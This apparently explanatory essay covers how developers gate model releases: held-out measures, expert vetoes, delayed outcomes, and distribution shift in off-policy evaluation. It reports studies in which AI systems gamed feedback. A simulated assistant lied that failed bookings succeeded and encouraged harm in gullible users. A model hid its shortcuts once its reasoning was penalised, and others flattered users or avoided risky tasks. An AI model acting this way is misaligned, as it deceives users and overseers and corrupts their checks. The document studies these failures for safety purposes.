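A gate based on predicted hearts would have passed the aggressive version, and the A/B test would have confirmed the decision. The separate helpfulness score showed the loss, even though it was also part of the training reward, because the developers had changed the balance between hearts and helpfulness. A gate with a minimum for each measure would have been more useful here than one that combined them into one total.

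The goodbyes account for little of the 28%. If messages with "bye" receive twice the usual number of hearts, the increase in such messages would raise the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. We can't tell from the number of hearts whether this is gaming, since some people may have enjoyed the conversations more.

Users also can't give low ratings for failures they don't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error tended to get bad ratings, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

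In another task, people discussed problems such as drug use with an assistant that acted as a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", so that these users would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

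This weakens the claim that real users keep a model honest, because the 98% who would have objected never received the harmful replies. The evidence is limited, since language models played the users and the scenarios were designed to reward gaming. But the effect didn't depend on telling the assistant that someone was gullible, and in tests where all users were gameable, it also appeared in larger models.

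### Measures kept out of training

A measure that played no part in training can reveal gaming if its errors differ from those of the reward. Return to the case in which true quality and the reward's error have equal variance, and add a second measure whose error also has that variance. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, a candidate selected for a gain of s on the reward will on average show a gain on the second measure of

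(1 + ρ) · s/2

The true gain is still s/2. With independent errors, the second measure shows a gain of s/2 on average. With ρ = 0.5 it shows three-quarters of the apparent gain, and with ρ = 1 it shows the full apparent gain and adds no information. In the GPT-4o case, ratings, preferences and daily return were nominally separate measures, but flattery could raise all of them.

Cursor's editing rate is a useful second measure. It is simple and has no obvious best value, but a sudden change prompts someone to look at what the model is doing. Cursor also watches for unwanted behaviour during training and occasionally adds a reward to discourage it, as it did when Composer began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. This can correct the fault, but the measure of that behaviour is then part of the training and no longer independent evidence.

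*Google's Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but the features of solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

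If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A gate that counted only admissions in the written reasoning would have recorded a 10% improvement. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

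Keeping a measure out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. If developers try 20 combinations of reward weights and release the candidate that does best on the second measure, they are also selecting for that measure's errors. Safety training can also make a measure less reliable. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data of their simulated therapist, it scored better on the benchmarks but remained about as harmful to the gameable users.

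In the booking task, using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the other model was less likely to recognise as harmful.

Newer models may game their rewards less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, a smaller share of the candidates that reach a gate would be harmful, but the gate would be no better at detecting those that are.

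### Experts who can block a release

Experts can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's testers did so in April 2025, but the company went ahead with the release despite their unease. Under its new rules, such a judgement can block a launch. The change matters because a precise, favourable A/B test result would otherwise usually outweigh a vague impression.

Letting testers block a release leads to more false blocks. They may reject a good candidate because they dislike its style or have got used to the current policy. Developers can measure this by mixing in unchanged copies of the current policy and counting how often the testers object to them.

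Experts can also be fooled, and if their ratings become part of the training reward, the model may learn what impresses them. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Even without such training, an expert who asks sensible questions may never see how the model treats a gullible user, so some testers should play vulnerable people. A model that can distinguish testers from the public could also behave better with testers.

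Companies can put pressure on experts too. A tester who knows that a launch date has been announced, or that managers overruled the last objection, may decide not to object. The power to block a release is more credible if the company records each objection before anyone sees the A/B results and requires a written reason for overruling it.

Experts can't spend days with each version when a new candidate arrives every five hours. They could review one version a week and compare it with the last one they approved, so that small increases in flattery don't add up unnoticed.

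### Delayed outcomes

A flattering answer may earn an immediate thumbs-up but leave the user worse off a month later. Developers can therefore check later outcomes, such as whether the user's problem stayed solved, an edit caused a fault, or a student passed the exam. A model usually has less influence over these than over a rating given seconds after its reply.

But a later measure can still favour the wrong candidate, as it did in the GPT-4o test, where users of the flattering version were more likely to come back each day. People may return because a product is useful or because they have become dependent on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 981 participants, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely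 people may use a chatbot more, but the finding is a reason not to treat use as a measure of wellbeing.

Commercial goals can turn a delayed outcome into a target even if it is never part of the training reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Developers who choose among candidate policies with such a goal in mind select for whatever brings people back.

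Real-world outcomes can also be gamed. Code may stay in place because it works, or because it is so tangled that nobody dares to change it. An assistant can lower the rate of later faults by declining difficult tasks, just as Composer avoided risky edits. Developers would have to count the tasks the assistant avoided as well as the results of those it completed.

Han and colleagues found that their approach worked for several kinds of immediate feedback, but they warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. These signals also arrive slowly. If a company tests a new candidate every five hours, it will have tested another 144 by the time a 30-day outcome arrives. That is too late to block the original candidate, but the company can use the outcome to learn which faster measures predicted the harm and deserve more weight in the gate.

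## When conditions change after the test

A pass is a guide to the future only if conditions after release resemble those of the test. For a chat assistant, they can change in three ways:

- Different people may use the assistant, or the same people may ask different things. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The same people may react differently to the same replies, for example because they have seen a better product elsewhere. This is concept drift.
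- The candidate may itself change what people ask or how they react. This is induced shift.

*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) illustrates covariate shift and concept drift with an American company that enters a new market. The new customers may differ in age and income, which is covariate shift. Customers of the same age and education may also want different things, which is concept drift. For example, young, educated Americans often store their data in the cloud, while similar people in some emerging markets may prefer flash drives.

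### An average that depends on who is asking

Suppose 80% of the assistant's users ask everyday questions and 20% ask legal ones. The candidate's thumbs-up rate is 2 points higher than the incumbent's on everyday questions. On legal questions it is 4 points lower, because the candidate attempts an answer where the incumbent recommended a lawyer. If s is the share of users with legal questions, the candidate's average gain is

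2(1 − s) − 4s = 2 − 6s

When s is 20%, the candidate's gain over the incumbent is 0.8 points. The gain falls to zero when s reaches one third, and at 40% the candidate is 0.4 points worse.

Developers who have results for each group can calculate the gain for any mix of groups. But Blanchet and colleagues point out that a log often contains too little data about a small group, which does little harm until the group grows. If each model had 1,000 ratings, only 200 of them would concern legal questions, and the standard error of the 4-point loss would be about 5 points.

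The table shows what each gate can detect.

| Gate | Different people or questions | Different reactions to the same replies | Changes caused by the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Only if each group has its own cases | No | No |
| Value estimate from logged data | Yes, for groups in the log, if the developers know the new mix | Past changes only | Rarely |
| Shadow run | Yes, up to the day of the run | No | No |
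| Canary release | Yes, during the trial | Yes, during the trial | Only those that appear quickly and among few users |

### Reweighting to a known population

If the developers know who the new users will be, they can reweight the log to resemble them. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) separates the change in situations from the change in policy, and each has its own ratio:

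V_new(π) = E_log[ (p_new(x)/p_log(x)) · (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) · r ]

Here p_log(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of situation x in the log and in the new population. If the share of legal questions is about to double to 40%, each legal record gets an extra weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each everyday record gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The estimated gain becomes 0.8 × 0.75 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 × 4 = −0.4 points, which is correct for the new mix. The reweighting reduces precision only slightly, because the extra weights alone leave an effective sample size of 80% of the log.

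With only two groups, the ratios are easy to calculate. For free text, the developers have to estimate them from samples of old and new questions. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) combines such estimates with a reward model in a doubly robust estimator.

The method requires the log to contain every kind of question that the new users will ask. It assumes that a given reply to a given question earns the same average reward as before, so it can't correct for concept drift. The developers also need a sample of the new users' questions, which they may have before a launch in another country but not before an unexpected news event.

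### Preparing for the worst population

When nobody knows how conditions will change, developers can ask how badly the candidate would do in the worst population within a certain distance of the logged one. Blanchet and colleagues measure distance by KL divergence. If R is the reward the candidate earns and K the largest divergence the developers want to allow for, the worst-case value is

V_K(π) = min { E_P[R] : KL(P‖P_log) ≤ K }

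This looks impossible to compute, because it covers infinitely many populations P. But it equals the solution of a problem with a single unknown number α:

V_K(π) = max over α > 0 of { −α · ln E_log[e^(−R/α)] − αK }

The worst-case population contains the same outcomes as the log, but weighted in proportion to e^(−R/α), so bad outcomes become more common. Both the questions and people's reactions to them may change.

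Blanchet and colleagues estimate the expectation with self-normalised importance weights. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary weights can fail here even with good overlap. In the earlier log of 100 replies, the weights averaged 1.15 instead of 1. Without normalising, this error would have the same effect as adding ln 1.15, or 0.14, to K. Kallus and colleagues also provide a doubly robust version for logs without recorded probabilities.

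In the two-reply example, an addition of 0.14 would be enormous. The candidate there has a value of 0.66 and the incumbent 0.54. The candidate's worst-case value is 0.59 with K = 0.01. It falls to 0.54 with K = 0.03, which removes the whole advantage, and to 0.44 with K = 0.1. A rise in legal questions from a fifth to a third of the total is a divergence of about 0.05. A gate that guarded against every change of that size would block this candidate and almost any other.

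The method is so cautious because its worst-case population has more of whichever users happened to be dissatisfied, whether or not they have anything else in common, rather than simply more legal questions. In simulations by Blanchet and colleagues, the worst-case value of a learned policy fell from 0.214 to 0.060 as K rose from 0.02 to 0.40. The lowest value among 100 random changes of each size fell only from 0.260 to 0.231. Real changes are probably less harmful than the theoretical worst case but more systematic than random ones, so a sensible allowance lies between the worst-case and random results.

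Comparing the candidate's worst case with the incumbent's value today is also unfair, because the incumbent would do worse in a bad population too. With K = 0.05, the incumbent's worst-case value is about 0.38. Developers should compare the two policies in the same population. If they allow only the mix of questions to change, and legal questions have never made up more than 30% of the total, the smallest gain is 2 − 6 × 0.3 = 0.2 points and the candidate passes.

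Several studies similarly restrict the possible changes. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) allows only people's reactions to change. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) sets separate limits on how much situations and rewards can change, then subtracts an allowance for the limited size of the log.

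Another weakness of KL divergence is that the set of populations can't include situations missing from the log. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, therefore use a distance that depends on how similar situations are, so the worst population may contain new questions that resemble logged ones. Wang and colleagues apply the same kind of distance to long sequences of decisions.

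All these methods need a limit on the size of the change. Blanchet and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between populations for which data already exist, such as different cities. A company could do the same with past months of its own traffic. They also suggest treating caution as an insurance premium. The developers first decide how much value they would give up if nothing changed, then choose the largest K that keeps the loss within that amount.

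### Forecasting from a trend

Some changes are gradual enough to predict. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past period, then fit a curve to these estimates and extend it. If Y is the list of estimates for periods 1 to k, the forecast for the next period is

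V̂ₖ₊₁ = φ(k+1)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

This is ordinary least-squares regression. φ(i) is a list of functions of time, and Φ is a table with one row φ(i) for each past period. With φ(i) = (i, 1), the curve is a straight line. Sines and cosines let it follow seasonal patterns.

Suppose a candidate's estimated values over the past five weeks are 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.62, while the incumbent's value has stayed at 0.61. The candidate would have been better in every week of the log, and its average is 0.66. But its forecast for next week is 0.60, below the incumbent's value. From oldest to newest, the formula gives the five weeks weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The two oldest weeks have negative weights because higher values in those weeks would make the decline steeper.

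The method assumes that the value changes smoothly and that the policy's actions don't affect the change. It can't predict a sudden jump, such as one caused by the arrival of a rival product.

### Recent logs or larger ones

Using only recent data is a simpler way to deal with change, but it leaves fewer records. Suppose a policy's value falls by b points a week, and one week of data gives an estimate with a standard error of σ points. If the developers average the last k weeks to predict the next one, their mean squared error is

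b²(k + 1)²/4 + σ²/k

The first term is the error from old data and the second is the random error. The table gives the results for b = 0.5 and σ = 2.

| Data used | Error from the decline | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Last three weeks | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Last ten weeks | 2.8 points | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
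| Straight line through ten weeks | 0 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

The three-week average is the best simple average. The straight line is slightly better, but only if the decline is steady. If the value falls equally for the candidate and the incumbent, the difference between them doesn't change, and the developers can use the larger log to compare them.

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. In a recommender system with seasonal tastes, all the methods did about equally well when tastes stayed fixed. As tastes changed faster, learning from only the latest data worked better than giving all past data equal weight, and forecasting worked better than either. In a diabetes simulation, learning from only the latest data did badly at every speed of change because it used too little information.

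### A gate that allows for a trend

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) turns the forecast into a safety test. The method computes a lower bound on the candidate's future value and an upper bound on the incumbent's, each with half the permitted error rate. The candidate passes only if its lower bound is higher than the incumbent's upper bound. The method finds these bounds by randomly reversing the signs of the regression errors to create many artificial histories, then measuring how much the forecast varies across them.

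They tested the gate on the simulated recommender system with a permitted error rate of 5%. The table shows how often each method did worse than the policy it started with.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and safety test | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

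The ordinary safety test did worst when change was slow, because slow change leaves the confidence interval narrow but around the wrong value. Fast change makes past results vary so much that the interval widens and the test blocks most updates. Companies that consider their traffic stable because it looks much the same from week to week may therefore be wrong to rely on the test.

The forecasting gate's average improvement was smaller than the ordinary test's when nothing changed (0.62 compared with 0.85), but larger when conditions changed fast (0.18 compared with 0.07). In the diabetes simulation, where the smoothness assumption didn't quite hold, both gates achieved similar improvements, but only the forecasting gate kept its error rate near 5%. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how conditions changed.

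### Learning how strict to be

A developer who doesn't know how fast conditions are changing also doesn't know which approval rule to use. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes running several rules side by side and gradually trusting those that have done well. The rules include approving every update, testing each update against a fixed standard, and approving nothing. After each batch of new data, the weight of every rule changes in proportion to

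e^(−λL)

where L is the average loss of the models that the rule approved, and λ controls the speed of learning. With λ = 1.6, a rule whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's gains 17% on it in each round and is nearly five times as influential after ten rounds. The system then combines the approved models according to these weights.

The system's main safeguard is that it can decline to make a prediction, for example by referring a patient to a doctor. Each time it declines, it incurs a fixed loss, c. If conditions don't change too much from one period to the next, the expected average loss across all periods is guaranteed to be at most c + ε, where ε is a margin that the developers choose. Within that limit, conditions may change in any way, even in response to the system's own decisions.

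In the simulations, ε was 0.6c, so the guarantee permitted an average loss 60% higher than that of never making a prediction. Because it limits only an average, it also permits bad periods. The actual results were better than the guarantee. Feng simulated 50 rounds with 75 cases each in four situations:

- The population changed whenever a standard test approved an update, so that the new model failed.
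- Small random changes occurred every four rounds.
- The population stayed the same and the updates improved.
- The population stayed the same but most updates were harmful.

No fixed rule was best in all four situations. Repeated testing worked well when the population was stable and badly when it changed after each approval. A version that learned from 12 rules did about as well as the best fixed rule in every situation, and clearly better when changes were small and frequent. It declined more often when the population changed after each approval and less often when the population was stable.

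Feng also used real hospital records from 2009 to 2019, with models that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. When a model was never updated, its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, while the learning gate and repeated testing both gave about 0.08. This hospital turned out not to need the gate's protection, which made the average loss slightly higher than approving every update.

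The method needs the correct answer for every case, and Feng excludes problems in which some outcomes stay unknown. The method would therefore need further work before it could gate updates to a chat assistant, because users rate only the replies they see.

### Changes that the candidate causes

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions influence what they predict. For example, if a traffic app predicts a slow journey on a road, drivers avoid that road and the journey becomes faster. Suppose the actual time in minutes is 60 − 0.5 × the predicted time. A prediction of 30 minutes then leads to a journey of 45. After retraining on this result, the app predicts 45, and the journey takes 37.5. With more rounds of retraining, the prediction settles at 40 minutes, which is also how long the journey takes.

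Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces doesn't change it. They work out when retraining leads to a stable model. It does in the traffic example because each extra minute in the prediction shortens the journey by less than a minute. If each extra minute shortened the journey by 1.2 minutes, the predictions would swing up and down more widely with each retraining.

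A shadow run shows how the candidate handles conversations shaped by the incumbent's replies, not the ones its own replies would produce. Induced shift creates the same gap across the whole population of users. Following *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), let D(π) be the distribution of situations and reactions that arises when policy π is in use. Before release, developers can at best estimate V(π, D(π₀)), the candidate's value under the conditions created by the incumbent, π₀, but its value to users after release is V(π, D(π)).

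Suppose word gets around that the assistant now answers legal questions, and the share of legal questions rises from 20% to 40%. The gate correctly measured a gain of 0.8 points, but the release brings a loss of 0.4. If nobody notices the new ability, the gain remains 0.8. The logs from before the release are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which will happen. A shadow run has the same limitation. A canary reveals changes in its own users' habits, but news and word of mouth may have little effect until everyone has the new model.

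A partial exception arises when the incumbent sometimes acts as the candidate would and the log records the consequences. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers later rewards for both walking and running. If each day of running lowers them by 1%, a robot that always runs will earn less after 23 days than the 8 points a day it would have earned by always walking.

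A forecast that treats the wear as an outside event will always rate running higher, because running yields more reward on any given day. The researchers instead use two sets of importance weights, one to estimate the reward the candidate would have received each day and the other to estimate how its actions would have changed the next day. In one simulation, the log came mostly from walking and the candidate mostly ran. The method correctly predicted that performance would fall faster after release than it had in the log.

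The method works only if the effects of each action follow a fixed pattern and the log contains enough examples of the candidate's behaviour. In simulations of worn motors and air ambulances, it predicted future values better than a forecast that ignored the policy's own effects, but its estimates sometimes varied greatly when change was fast. Such a log would not include a public reputation for legal advice.

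The robot also shows why a stable policy may be a bad one. Running gives more reward today than walking, however worn the motors are, so retraining on recent data will keep producing a policy that runs. A gate based on daily rewards would block a candidate policy that walks, although walking is better in the long run. This matters because retraining tends towards stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continually updated learners reaches stability, no matter how their predictions affect the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for language models.

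These results don't show how large induced shifts are in practice. In OpenAI's replay study, most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment rather than from old prompts. But a candidate with a new ability could lead users to ask quite different questions.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect such changes from a stream of data once a model is in use. A company with a holdback group can also compare users of the new model with those who still have the old one. If legal questions increase only among users of the new model, that model is the likely cause. If they increase in both groups, the cause may be an outside event or the new model's publicity.

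### Approvals that expire

Since a test describes conditions at one time, developers can give each approval an expiry date. Suppose the lower bound on the candidate's gain is m points, and past data suggest that the gain shrinks by at most v points a week. The approval should then last no longer than

m/v weeks

With m = 1.5 and v = 0.25, that is six weeks. A candidate that only just passes needs another test almost immediately.

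In Feng's second real dataset, a model with no expiry date eventually became worse than making no prediction. The model was trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict how many stars each reviewer had given. Its average error rose steadily from 0.85 stars to 1.15 by 2018. Feng set the penalty for declining to predict at 1 star, which the model's error would have passed after about five years if it rose at a constant rate.

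When an approval expires, developers must decide what to use instead. Going back to an older model is not automatically safe, because its last test is even older. Developers should therefore test the fallback at the same time as the current model. They also need fresh data, since repeating the test on the old log would produce the same result.

When a company releases a new model every five hours, most models are replaced before they expire. The test cases, reward models and thresholds stay in use much longer, so they need expiry dates too. For instance, an answer key for tax questions should expire when the law changes.

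A fixed date doesn't protect against a sudden change soon after the test, so developers can add conditions that end an approval early. In the example with legal questions, they could require a new test as soon as legal questions exceed 30% of traffic, before the candidate's average advantage disappears at one third. They can monitor this share without waiting for ratings. A change in how people react to the same replies is harder to notice, because it appears only in ratings and later outcomes.
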